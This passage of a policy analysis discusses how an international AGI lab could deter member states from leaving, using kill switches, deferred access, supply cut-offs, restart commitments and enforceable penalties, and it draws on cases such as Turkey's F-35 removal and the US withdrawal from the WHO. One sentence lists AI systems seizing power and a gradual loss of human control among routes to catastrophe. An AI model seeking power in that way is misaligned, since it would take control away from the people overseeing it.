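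Split keys protect weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. A host that controls the building could try to copy the decrypted weights, and it could also disconnect a kill switch. A chip that shuts down unless it regularly receives new permission would be harder to defeat, because cutting the connection would stop the chip.

The plan doesn't specify whether one government could use a kill switch alone. If it could, and each of the nine governments had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or in a dispute, the lab would have a 17% chance each year of at least one shutdown. Requiring two governments to act together would reduce this risk but make the switch slower in an emergency.

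The treaty also has to cover what happens when a founder leaves. The lab should cancel the leaver's switch, because otherwise the leaver could threaten to shut down the lab. It should also re-encrypt the weights under new keys. But if a simple majority could cancel switches, the United States could cancel everyone else's before seizing the project, so cancellation should require the consent of two thirds of the founders, as unlocking the weights does.

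Chips that could support this were still a proposal in April 2025, when *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* assessed what they would require. Manufacturers already sell security modules, but they design most of them for commercial threats and often rush the testing. Governments could build on open-source designs or develop a new one together, justifying each choice so that nobody could hide a weakness. If they didn't trust each other enough for that, two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and the chip would lock whenever the processors disagreed. The sealed casing is the hardest part, because engineers have no well-established way to prove it resists tampering.

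Inspecting the finished chips would help only against large-scale cheating. The study suggests testing perhaps one chip in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, the testers would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. But a thief might need only one compromised chip to extract a model, and the testers would miss it 99.9% of the time.

Later work doesn't suggest that the technology is ready. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists controls built into chips among the things an American government project should explore. In January 2026, Forethought still proposed split keys only if they were technically feasible. Founders who sign before the hardware exists should rely on simpler protections, such as spreading the machines across several countries and keeping a copy of the weights with a custodian outside the host state.

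### Staff who go home

Encryption cannot protect what researchers remember, but the lab can influence how much each member's staff learn and whether those staff go home when their government leaves the lab.

Whether researchers can stay after their government withdraws depends largely on who employs them. A seconded researcher remains on the home government's payroll, so a government that plans to leave can recall its whole team. A researcher whom the lab employs directly can choose to stay, if the host country lets them keep their residence and work permits. This is easier in EFAI, because EU citizens can generally work in any member state.

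Governments could still press their citizens to return. Forethought suggests that countries might threaten to ban their nationals from American AI projects to win a place in an international project. The same kind of ban would let a departing member pull its people out of the lab. The treaty could prohibit such bans, though it couldn't stop a government from appealing to patriotism or offering better jobs.

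The theory of deferred pay is about employees, so it fits researchers better than states. Giving 500 key researchers $1 million each, vesting over several years, would cost $500 million, less than a tenth of what Abecassis and colleagues expect a leading training run to cost in 2028. A rival program could compensate researchers for the money they gave up, but that would make leaving more expensive for the state behind the program.

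Akerlof and Katz suggest giving new workers jobs that are easy to monitor until they have enough to lose. A lab could start a new member's staff on testing or applications and move them to designing training runs as the member's unvested access grows. This would slow research if the best people came from the newest members.

Delay also makes know-how less valuable. Suppose a leaver's staff have know-how worth 40, and it loses half its value every year. If they wait a year before joining a rival program, the temptation to leave falls by 20. The lab can't enforce that wait inside another country, but it can make the leaver's vested access conditional on it.

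## Cutting a leaver off from chips, cloud computing and suppliers

A leaver that forfeits money, deposits and unvested access loses only what it put into the lab or hoped to get out of it. With linkage, it loses things from outside the lab, such as access to chips, cloud computing and suppliers, so the loss can be much larger.

Suppose a state has paid €500 million into a lab, and its companies and public services buy €10 billion of chips and cloud computing a year from firms in other member states. If those firms stop selling to it and substitutes cost 30% more, leaving would cost the state €3 billion a year, while forfeiting its contribution would cost it at most €500 million.

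Losing its suppliers also makes a leaver less likely to succeed alone. In the earlier example, a member with a 10% share of the lab and a 30% chance of finishing first on its own gains 120 by leaving. If a chip shortage cuts that chance to 12%, the member gains only 12, before counting the damage to the rest of its economy.

### How quickly a cut would hurt

| Stage | Who controls it | When a cut starts to hurt | What the leaver still has |
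|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced type | After years for new machines, sooner for spare parts and servicing | Machines already installed |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC of Taiwan makes most leading AI chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory they need | After several months | Chips in stock |
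| Chip design | Nvidia and other American companies | At the next delivery | Chips already installed |
| Cloud computing | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Within hours | Only its own machines |

The United States has some power over every stage. ASML's most advanced machines need a light source from San Diego, and American export rules can cover foreign goods that depend on American technology. In May 2020 Washington used those rules to stop chipmakers abroad from producing chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. Huawei stockpiled chips until TSMC's deliveries ended four months later. Its revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold one of its phone businesses. By August 2023 it was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in a Chinese factory.

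Three years could be too long in a race for AGI, so a cut like this might still decide the outcome. But the four months of warning helped Huawei, so a lab should freeze deliveries on the day a member gives notice and watch for unusually large orders before that.

A leaver's installed chips would keep it near the frontier for perhaps a year or two. Abecassis and colleagues expect the cost of the leading training run to rise 2.4-fold between 2027 and 2028. If chip prices stayed the same, a leaver with enough chips to complete the 2027 run in 100 days could complete the 2028 run in about 236 days. After another year of the same growth, the 2029 run would take it more than 550 days.

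Cloud customers have no such reserve. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites an EU estimate that the bloc relies on outside providers for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

### Handing over the chips

The strictest exit terms for an AI agreement come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a ban led by the United States and China. Its withdrawal clause, Article XV, could suit a joint lab, though the draft doesn't create one.

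A state may leave only if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and it must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must help the others certify that it won't be able to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also move its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of its territory and into the control of approved parties, or permanently disable them. The rule covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

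The state also remains subject to Article XII after it leaves. If there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, any party may take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The parties should try sanctions and diplomacy first, except in emergencies. The agreement's governing council reviews whether each action is necessary and proportionate.

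Scher and colleagues acknowledge that effective barriers to withdrawal are hard to create. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions. They say their surrender terms go further than the withdrawal clauses they readily found in earlier treaties.

A government that leaves in order to race has little reason to hand over its chips, so the surrender clause is only as strong as the threat of force behind it. A refusal would at least warn the other members early. Scher and colleagues mention several stronger measures that their draft omits: the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, chips could require regular approval from several states to keep working, or members could place key infrastructure in third countries. Using third countries looks most useful for a lab, because the host country could seize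 the machines without the leaver's cooperation and nobody would have to invent new hardware.

Article XV is very harsh on a state that leaves peacefully. The limit of 16 chips is low enough to cover an ordinary company's servers, so a government with no interest in superintelligence would still have to give up much of its domestic AI capacity. Forethought's plan is milder because it would ban AI-related trade only with a state that lost its good standing.

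However, Forethought would let even an offender keep the machines it already had. To make the lab hard to match, the plan would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. A leaver that could complete an ordinary leading run in 100 days would need 300 to 1,000 days to match one of these. The trade ban would also depend on Taiwan, which isn't a founding member and would have to promise not to supply offenders.

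### Turkey's removal from the F-35 program

Turkey's removal from the F-35 fighter program is an example of partners cutting off a member. Turkey joined in 2002 and planned to buy 100 aircraft. Its companies made more than 900 of the parts. When Turkey decided to buy the Russian S-400 air defence system, the United States warned that Turkey would lose its place in the program, because operating the two together could help Russia learn how to detect the F-35. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July 2019, and Washington announced Turkey's removal five days later.

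Turkey said it had already paid about $1.4 billion. The Pentagon estimated that Turkish industry would lose more than $9 billion in future work, while finding new suppliers would cost the United States $500–600 million. On those estimates, Turkey would lose at least $15 for every dollar the United States spent. The Pentagon had hoped to stop using Turkish parts by March 2020, but some Turkish firms were still supplying them in 2022.

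Turkey had received no F-35s by the end of 2025. It had kept developing its own fighter, the KAAN, which first flew in February 2024. The KAAN used American engines, so the United States could still delay it by refusing export licences. The United States had approved the sale of 40 new F-16s, an older fighter, days after Turkey ratified Sweden's entry into NATO. In October 2025 Turkey ordered 20 Eurofighters from Britain for about £8 billion.

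Turkey did not change its decision despite a large, explicit threat from a government willing to carry it out. It may have doubted the threat, or valued the Russian system and its independence more than the F-35. Turkey had started the KAAN program years before its removal from the F-35 program, but the removal gave it more reason to finish KAAN. A lab's members should expect a determined government to replace lost supplies with a mix of home production and other sellers, though doing so would be expensive and take several years.

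### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly it could cut off its allies from frontier AI. On 9 June the American company Anthropic released two models: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

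Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it had an interest in playing down the danger. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the government was thinking about cybersecurity at home and hardly considered its allies.

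Those allies objected, but they also asked for access. The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe a reliable partner rather than a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). At that month's G7 summit, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The Indian Express reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that nobody would pay for models that might disappear at any moment.

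European researchers disagreed about what to do next. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin says Europe needs to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that it could compete with models like Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade.

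Leicht sets out the argument that a country needs to build its own frontier AI system, whatever the cost. The argument assumes that frontier AI gives its owners a decisive advantage and that the United States can't be relied on. Leicht has long doubted both assumptions but thinks the evidence for them is growing.

Europe's steps since then have been more modest. In November 2026 the European Commission estimated that "tech sovereignty" would need at least €500 billion of investment, but it was mobilising only about €30 billion, for seven large AI computing centres, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. *BMW, Nokia și Airbus își unesc forțele* reports that a planned European chip design centre aims to produce its first designs in 2028 and would still need someone else to manufacture them. The cut-off also cannot have been the original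 cause of EFAI, because EFAI's apparent forerunner dates from before February.

European companies also kept buying American services. A researcher at France's national research centre told Raconteur that most European businesses still put performance and rapid adoption ahead of sovereignty. That is better evidence than the cloud deals the magazine cites, which Thales and Telefónica signed with Google in May, before the cut-off. Three weeks without one company's newest models may have been too short to change businesses' priorities, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

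The episode suggests that a lab's threat to cut off leavers is weaker if loyal members can also be cut off at random. Suppose a leaver has an 80% chance of losing supplies worth 50, and a loyal member has a 20% chance of losing them for an unrelated reason. Leaving then raises the expected loss by 30, rather than the 40 it would be if loyal members faced no risk. That risk also gives loyal members a reason to find other suppliers. A member that replaces a fifth of its original supplies each year would lose only 20 from a cut after three years, compared with 50 at signing.

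The lab should therefore specify which breaches allow it to cut off a member, and promise to keep supplying members that haven't committed one. It also needs to know which users belong to which member, so that it can cut off a leaver without cutting off everyone else.

### Who can cut off whom

Cutting off a leaver works best against small members that buy most of their technology abroad. New Zealand, for example, has little to withhold in return. The United States would be the hardest member to punish, and its exit would do the most harm.

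The other founders in Forethought's plan would still have some power over the United States. Forethought suggests that they could try to persuade it to join by threatening to withhold chips or lithography machines, supply China instead, or close their markets to American AI. They could make the same threats if it later tried to leave. But Forethought thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan asks little of the United States. Giving up sole control of a nearly finished AGI would be a much bigger sacrifice.

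The Dutch threat would also take effect slowly. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's deliveries, American data centres would keep every chip they had. Suppose American losses would eventually total 300 but would begin only after two years. A US government that expected to build AGI alone within 18 months could ignore them. It could also cut off Dutch cloud customers within hours and stop supplying the light source that ASML's machines need.

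Suppliers can exert pressure faster when they sell inputs that factories constantly use up. In April 2025 China restricted exports of several rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and some carmakers had to halt production within weeks. In May the United States told makers of chip-design software to stop selling to China, then dropped the restriction in early July as part of a truce in which China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. South Korea's memory chips might give it similar leverage in a joint lab, because new AI processors can't work without memory. ASML could also exert pressure faster by withholding spare parts and servicing.

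The founders could strengthen their position by keeping more of the lab's machines outside the United States. Forethought's plan already puts half of them abroad, and the host countries could seize those on the day the United States left, though American companies would still have their own data centres.

In a lab without the United States, linkage could work against the members that stay. Leicht proposes a frontier project led by the EU, Canada and Australia, and warns that Washington could lure away a participant such as Britain with data-centre investment and an exemption from export controls. If leaving gains Britain 30 and the American offer is worth another 40, the expected penalty needed to keep Britain in rises from 30 to 70. Leicht suggests that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance. EFAI has a similar weakness because its partner AMD must follow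 American export rules.

### Why dependence discourages investment

If a lab can easily cut off its members, they may invest too little. Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, calls this a political hold-up problem, in which a state passes up a productive investment because it would let another state demand political concessions.

Suppose a member could spend 100 on a data centre that would earn 130 but needs another member's chips. Once the member has spent the money, the supplier could threaten to withhold spare parts unless it gets a concession that would cost the member 40. The member would rather concede than lose the data centre, so it ends up 10 worse off than if it had never built. If the chance of such a demand is above 75%, the member shouldn't build.

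Carnegie finds that World Trade Organization membership raises trade most between politically dissimilar states, which have the most reason to fear this kind of pressure. Membership also increases investment in fixed capital and trade in goods that depend heavily on contracts. Carnegie concludes that institutions can ease the hold-up problem by helping to enforce agreements. The evidence covers ordinary trade, in which a supplier has much less at stake than control of AGI, but the same fear could easily stop a lab's members from building systems that depend on each other's chips.

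A lab could reduce the problem by cutting off a member only if the panel that rules on deposits certifies that the member has defected. It could also guarantee spare parts for machines that members have already paid for, unless the panel finds a breach. These limits would make the threat less flexible, but they would give members more reason to build the data centres that the lab needs.

### What trade law allows

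WTO rules generally forbid governments from banning exports or favouring some members over others. They make an exception for actions a government considers necessary for its essential security, but only in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided that it could check whether such an emergency existed.

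A secret program to build superintelligence might qualify as an emergency. The exception would be much harder to apply to a friendly state that withdrew openly and trained nothing, so WTO law is another reason to reserve linkage for defection. In practice, a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019.

The founders could ask the WTO for a waiver, which requires the support of three quarters of its members. The WTO granted one in 2003 so that participants in the Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop trade in diamonds that finance wars, could ban rough-diamond trade with countries outside the scheme. The founders could also consent to supply cuts in the lab's own treaty, though a WTO panel might not accept that as a defence.

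EFAI has much less freedom to use linkage. A state that left the lab would still be in the EU's single market, where the other members can restrict exports to it only on narrow grounds such as public security. They could cut it off from the lab's own services, but they couldn't tell their companies to stop selling it chips just because it had left.

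## Promises by the remaining members to restart national programs

A commitment to restart national AI programs doesn't depend on suppliers. If the other members resume theirs, a state that leaves to be alone at the frontier soon has competitors there.

In the earlier example, a member with a 10% share of the lab gains 120 by leaving if it has a 30% chance of finishing first on its own. If rival programs cut that chance to 10%, it gains nothing by leaving.

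The threat to restart national programs can deter a member from leaving only if those programs have stopped. They would have stopped under Forethought's plan, but EFAI's members would have no programs to restart.

### Atomic plants in several countries

The idea goes back to 1946, when only the United States had atomic weapons. Consultants led by David Lilienthal wrote the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. The report proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. Nations would keep the safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence.

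Any country that hosted the plants could seize them. The consultants thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token against the host's army. They proposed that the authority's charter include a plan for where to put plants and stockpiles, so that several nations would have similar ones on their soil. If one nation seized its share, the others would still have theirs, and "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage". A seizure would also be an unmistakable warning to the others, who could respond alone or together.

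The consultants also wanted to limit what a country could gain from a seizure. The authority would keep stockpiles small and, where possible, treat the material to make it unsuitable for bombs. A country that diverted the fuel from one of the safer power reactors might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

Bernard Baruch amended the plan before presenting it to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it, so the proposal to spread plants among nations was never tested as a deterrent. It still improves on a promise alone, because the other nations would take over working plants instead of rebuilding programs they had closed. A joint AI lab could do the same with data centres in several member states, each with engineers who know how to train the latest model.

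### Whether the others would split up

A promise to stop cooperating for good once anybody cheats is what game theorists call a trigger strategy. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, show its weakness with two players who face the same choice again and again. In each cell, A's payoff comes first:

| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
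| **A cheats** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

As in the earlier example of repeated rounds, B's threat to cheat forever if A cheats once can outweigh A's gain from cheating, here if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But if B carried out the threat, B would lose 2 a round, as much as A would. A could then propose that they go back to getting 2 each, and B would gain by agreeing. The threat doesn't deter A if A expects B to agree.

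Farrell and Maskin call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players in a position that both like less than another position the agreement provides for. A punishment of endless mutual cheating fails this test, but one that rewards the injured player can pass. Suppose A's punishment is to cooperate for one round while B cheats, after which both cooperate again. A gets −1 in that round and B gets 3, so B doesn't want to skip it. This punishment deters A under the same condition as endless mutual cheating, a one-in-three chance of another round. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in one of the general proofs and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions, but this small example can be checked by hand.

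For a lab, the equivalent would be to let the offender return on poor terms. It might have to hand over what it had built and pay its full contribution for two years without any access to the models. The other members would be glad to apply this punishment, but it works only if the offender wants to return, and a state that expects to win alone would not want to.

What matters then is how the remaining members treat one another. Suppose staying in a cautious, slow-moving lab is worth 100 to each member, and one of them leaves to race ahead. The values here are invented:

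| What the remaining members do | Value to each of them | Value to the leaver |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on together at the old pace | 70 | 130 |
| Split up and restart national programs | 40 | 80 |
| Carry on together at greater speed | 75 | 70 |

If the member believed that its exit would break up the lab, it would stay, because 80 is less than 100. But once it has gone, splitting up would leave each of the others 30 worse off than carrying on as before, so the threat is not credible. The softer promise to carry on together at greater speed is credible, because speeding up would leave the others 5 better off than keeping to the old pace, and it would also hurt the leaver more.

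Restarting national programs hurts the remaining members more than continuing together, because each loses the use of the others' chips. Suppose four members each hold a quarter of the lab's chips, and a training run takes the whole lab 100 days. If one leaves and the other three stay together, they need 133 days. If they split up, each of them needs 400 days, the same as the leaver. Models with only two countries, such as Gan's, leave out the option of staying together because the injured country has no partner left.

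The lab could still break up without anyone planning it. Katzke and Futerman suppose that members would rather cooperate but will race if they expect others to. If so, one exit could make the rest nervous enough to leave too. A treaty that promised a break-up after the first exit would encourage members to expect a race.

Farrell and Maskin studied two players and doubted that their test was enough for three or more, since smaller groups could make their own deals. For example, a leaver might offer one of the remaining members access to its models in return for blocking the faster program. Their work also suggests that very unequal partnerships are hard to hold together with such threats. When two firms compete on price, an agreement to share the full monopoly profit survives renegotiation only if each firm gets almost a third of it. A firm with less has so little to lose that its rival can't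 punish it without giving up profits of its own. A member with a 1% share of a lab may be in a similar position.

### What the naval powers did

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of the leading naval powers, contained something close to a restart commitment. If one power gave two years' notice, the treaty would end for all of them. Japan gave notice in December 1934, even though this freed the United States and Britain, both richer than Japan, to build warships to compete with it from 1937.

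The others had prepared a joint response in advance and preferred looser common limits to none. In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty with limits that would loosen if Japan stayed outside. Japan did, so the largest permitted gun went from 14 inches to 16, and in 1938 the three countries raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000. They shared limits but not a research program, so they had less to lose by splitting up than the members of a lab would.

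The threat of a restart did not keep Japan in the naval treaty. The first new American battleship entered service in April 1941, more than six years after Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. That was soon enough only because Japan's own new battleships took just as long.

### Whether a restart would come in time

The remaining members of a lab might have to build data centres while the member that left was already training. Finke recommends four months' notice, but for a different case, where an outsider has the chips and still has to build the data centres. Four months is also short by diplomatic standards, at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements in an earlier study.

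Suppose a leaver has its own chips ready and begins a 100-day training run on the day its four months' notice expires. The run finishes early in month 8. A remaining member that starts building on the day of the notice can finish its own run at the same time if it matches the four-month construction record. If building takes 12 months, as in the fastest plan for a gigawatt site, it finishes in month 16, about eight months behind the leaver. This gap is longer than the American lead over China that Finke cites.

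Secret defection is worse because the remaining members get no notice to restart their own programs. If they discover the defector's program when its training run is half complete, they will be more than five months late even if they match the record construction time. Construction times could change, and members that track chip deliveries may get earlier warning.

The remaining members do much better if they already have working machines. In the earlier example, three members that stay together could start on the day of the notice and finish their 133-day run in month 5, well before the leaver. A lab that relies on its members to build machines after an exit should therefore ask for at least twelve months' notice, while one with working sites in several countries could manage with four. A fast response matters most late in the project, when little work remains.

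### Idle teams and chips

Members could restart national programs faster if they kept national teams and data centres in reserve, but a reserve also makes it easier for its owner to leave. Using the values above, suppose the others have a 40% chance of responding in time. Leaving is then worth 130 − 0.4 × 60, or 106, so the member leaves. Now suppose every member keeps a reserve, which raises the chance of a timely response to 80% but also adds 20 to the value of leaving. Leaving is then worth 150 − 0.8 × 60, or 102, so the member still leaves, and any of the others might too.

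A member has less reason to leave if the lab owns the reserve machines and staffs them with mixed teams, because a leaver then gains only what it can seize at home. If that gain is worth 5 instead of 20, leaving is worth 87 and the member stays. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 similarly proposed that an international authority own the nuclear plants, rather than the nations that hosted them.

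Reserve chips could run finished models for hospitals and ministries, and the staff could work on safety tests. But the consultants could leave some reactors in national hands because turning the fuel into weapons took years, whereas a data centre that serves users might switch to training much sooner. They also thought it far easier to spot a prohibited operation than to catch a lawful one breaking its rules. National reserves would give every member a lawful operation that it could use to conceal violations.

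### When the strongest member leaves

In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States. The consultants admitted that other countries had no protection except America's peaceful intentions or secret programs of their own. They also reassured American readers that some plants would stay in the country throughout the transition. If the plan broke down, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", which was a problem for every other country.

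Forethought's plan would start from a similar imbalance. Suppose the lab has 100 units of computing power, half of them in the United States, and American companies have another 150. If the United States leaves, it has 200 units and the other eight founders have 50. A training run that takes the United States 100 days would take the others 400 days if they worked together, or about 3,200 days each if they divided their computing power evenly and worked separately. Keeping a promise to restart national programs would therefore help the country that left by slowing the remaining members.

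The threat could become more serious if the lab spread its machines and know-how among the members as it progressed. The consultants distinguished America's monopoly of knowledge from its monopoly of plants, and expected their plan to end both over several years. They suggested that the charter might hold back some steps until the authority had completed others. A lab's treaty could likewise forbid training runs above a certain size until sites outside the United States could complete them unaided. Engineers from other countries would also have to work on those runs, since the contractors that Forethought names are mostly American. The United States might well refuse, because each step would make it easier for the other members to continue without it.

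### A penalty that is itself a race

One objection to these promises is that the remaining members would punish a member for starting a dangerous race by joining it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes catastrophe more likely because it rewards speed over caution. They list five ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe: AI systems seizing power, people misusing obedient systems, a preventive war, a build-up of smaller shocks, and a gradual loss of human control. These rest on largely separate assumptions, so doubts about one do little to rule out the others.

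This danger also weakens the threat, as it did in Gan's model. If the risk of accidents cuts the value of speeding up from 75 to 65 for the remaining members, they are better off keeping the old pace, which is worth 70. A member that knows this can expect the full 130 if it leaves.

Defenders of the threat can reply that nobody has to carry it out if it deters members from leaving. Suppose that without a restart commitment there is a 40% chance over ten years that a member leaves to race, and that such an exit adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. With the commitment, the chance of an exit falls to 15%, but an exit would start a wider race and add 10 points. The commitment then reduces the expected added risk from 2 points to 1.5.

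False alarms can reverse this result. If there is also a 3% chance each year that members restart because of a false alarm, the chance of a race within ten years rises to 37% and the added risk rises to 3.7 percentage points. On these figures, the commitment makes the world safer only if the chance of a false alarm causing a restart is below about 0.6% a year.

To reduce this danger, the treaty can lift the limits on the other members after a certified defection but not oblige them to train. They could start with reversible steps, such as moving engineers and preparing machines, and give the accused state 30 days to open its sites to inspectors before starting a larger run. The three members with working machines could wait that long and still finish before the leaver. Members that had to build from nothing could not, so they would face the most pressure to act on a false alarm. The treaty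 should also set the terms on which a leaver can end its program and return, because otherwise the leaver has no reason to stop once the others have restarted their programs.

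## Getting a penalty applied when no court can compel a state

A promise to restart national programs fails if the remaining members would rather not carry it out. A fine fails if the members don't impose it or the leaver doesn't pay it. If the members have a 70% chance of imposing the fine, and the leaver has a 60% chance of paying once it is imposed, then q, the chance that the leaver suffers the penalty, is 42%. The fine would then have to be about 71 to offset a temptation of 30.

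The lab doesn't have to collect a penalty that comes out of a deposit already in custody. For any other penalty, q depends on what reasons a government has to pay a bill that no court can enforce.

### Why governments repay their debts

Economists have argued since the early 1980s about why governments repay loans when no court can compel them to. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, explain repayment by reputation. A government that defaults will find it hard to borrow again, and a country whose income rises and falls needs loans in the bad years. If future credit is worth 120 to a country, it will repay a debt of 100 but not one of 130, and lenders who know this won't lend it more than 120.

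In *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) reply that reputation can't support lending to small countries under fairly general conditions, so lenders need direct sanctions. In their argument, a government defaults when its debt is large, then invests abroad the money it would have repaid. In bad years it draws on those investments instead of borrowing, so it no longer needs the lenders' good opinion. The argument is weaker if the defaulter has nowhere safe to invest. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff also consider collateral, but set it aside because most poor countries hold little abroad compared with what they owe.

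In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), Michael Tomz examines three centuries of lending and concludes that governments repay their debts to protect their reputations. New borrowers paid higher interest until they had built up a record of repayment. Investors were more forgiving of a default in hard times than of one by a government that could have paid. Tomz found little evidence that creditors' governments used force or trade retaliation to collect debts. Mitchener and Weidenmier, in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment*, find instead that gunboats and foreign control of a defaulter's finances were common and effective from 1870 to 1913.

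If Eaton and Gersovitz are right that reputation makes states pay, a leaver that values future cooperation with the other members at 100 will pay an exit penalty of 50. But if it sees a 60% chance that it will build AGI alone and no longer need them, that cooperation is worth only 40 to it, and it won't pay. Reputation would therefore help to enforce penalties for early exits, but not for exits near the end of the project.

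Bulow and Rogoff's argument is more pessimistic. A state that leaves takes know-how that replaces what its partners would have supplied, much as money invested abroad replaces future loans for a state that defaults. Even in the early years, only losses that the partners can impose directly would then deter a state from leaving. On Tomz's account, a state with a long record of keeping agreements has the most to lose by leaving, and one with a good excuse loses little.

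The members that impose the penalty also have a reputation to protect, because if they waive it for one leaver, the next will expect the same. That motive also fades if they think the lab is nearly finished. Britain's payment to the European Union doesn't settle how much reputation matters, because Britain wanted a trade deal as well as a good name. A cautious drafter could count on some reputational pressure when a member withdraws early and openly, but should assume none when estimating q for a late defection.

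### Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for 2008 to 2012. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus an extra 30%. If it emitted 100 million tonnes too much, it would have to cut 130 million tonnes. It also lost the right to sell emission permits.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2010 they were about 17% above it. The government put the cost of complying at around C$14 billion. It announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and the required year's notice ended about two weeks before the commitment period did. Canada therefore left lawfully before anyone could find that it had missed its target.

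The penalty was weak even for countries that stayed. It applied to the next period's targets, but each country could refuse those targets, and Japan and Russia did. *Enforcing the Kyoto Protocol* (2007) had already concluded that the penalties would bring an offender back into compliance only in exceptional circumstances.

To keep a member from avoiding a penalty by leaving first, as Canada did, a lab could check compliance every few months and make each penalty due immediately. Under the general law of treaties, a former member still owes debts that arose before it left, but Canada left before its debt arose. A penalty should also never depend on the offender's consent to a later agreement.

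### The American debt to the World Health Organization

The United States declared its exit from the World Health Organization (WHO) complete on 22 January 2026, without paying what it owed. In 1948, it had reserved the right to leave and made payment a condition of doing so. A State Department official nevertheless denied that it had to pay before leaving, according to Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*.

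Estimates of the debt vary. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* gives at least $133 million, and Prothom Alo gives about $260 million. The WHO's own figure is about $280 million, according to The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*. The lowest figure may be about half the others because the WHO bills large contributors partly in Swiss francs. The head of the WHO says it has received nothing towards the arrears, according to Dawn's *Departing US still owes money, says WHO chief*.

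The other members had few ways to respond. Just Security argues that the United States is still legally a member because it hasn't met its own condition. In May 2026 a committee of the WHO's assembly agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the debt remained unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. But the United States had already said it wouldn't attend even as an observer, so it had little use for a vote.

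The same threat worked on Iran, which wanted to keep its vote. Iran was $3.29 million in arrears and paid enough before the assembly to avoid suspension. A penalty that takes away membership rights can get a state to pay its dues, but not once the state has decided to leave.

The WHO was also in a poor position to start a dispute. The American exit forced it to cut its planned base budget by 21% and lay off nearly a quarter of its staff. When its executive board discussed the withdrawal in February, Israel was the only one of 34 members to comment, according to AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). Many of the others presumably hoped the United States would return.

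In 1949 and 1950, seven Soviet-bloc states announced that they were leaving the WHO. The organisation treated them as inactive members and, when they returned a few years later, accepted only a fraction of their unpaid dues.

The United States did suffer one loss that nobody had to vote for, which was data from other countries that could warn of a new pandemic. American officials admitted that they hadn't worked out how to replace it. A state that left the lab would lose hosted access in the same way, because that access ends with membership.

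A state can also stop paying without leaving. The United States remains in the United Nations, but by February 2026 it had paid only about $160 million of the more than $4 billion it owed, Reuters (2026) reported. The lab therefore has to penalize non-payment by members that stay, or a state could keep its access without contributing.

### What happens to states after they leave

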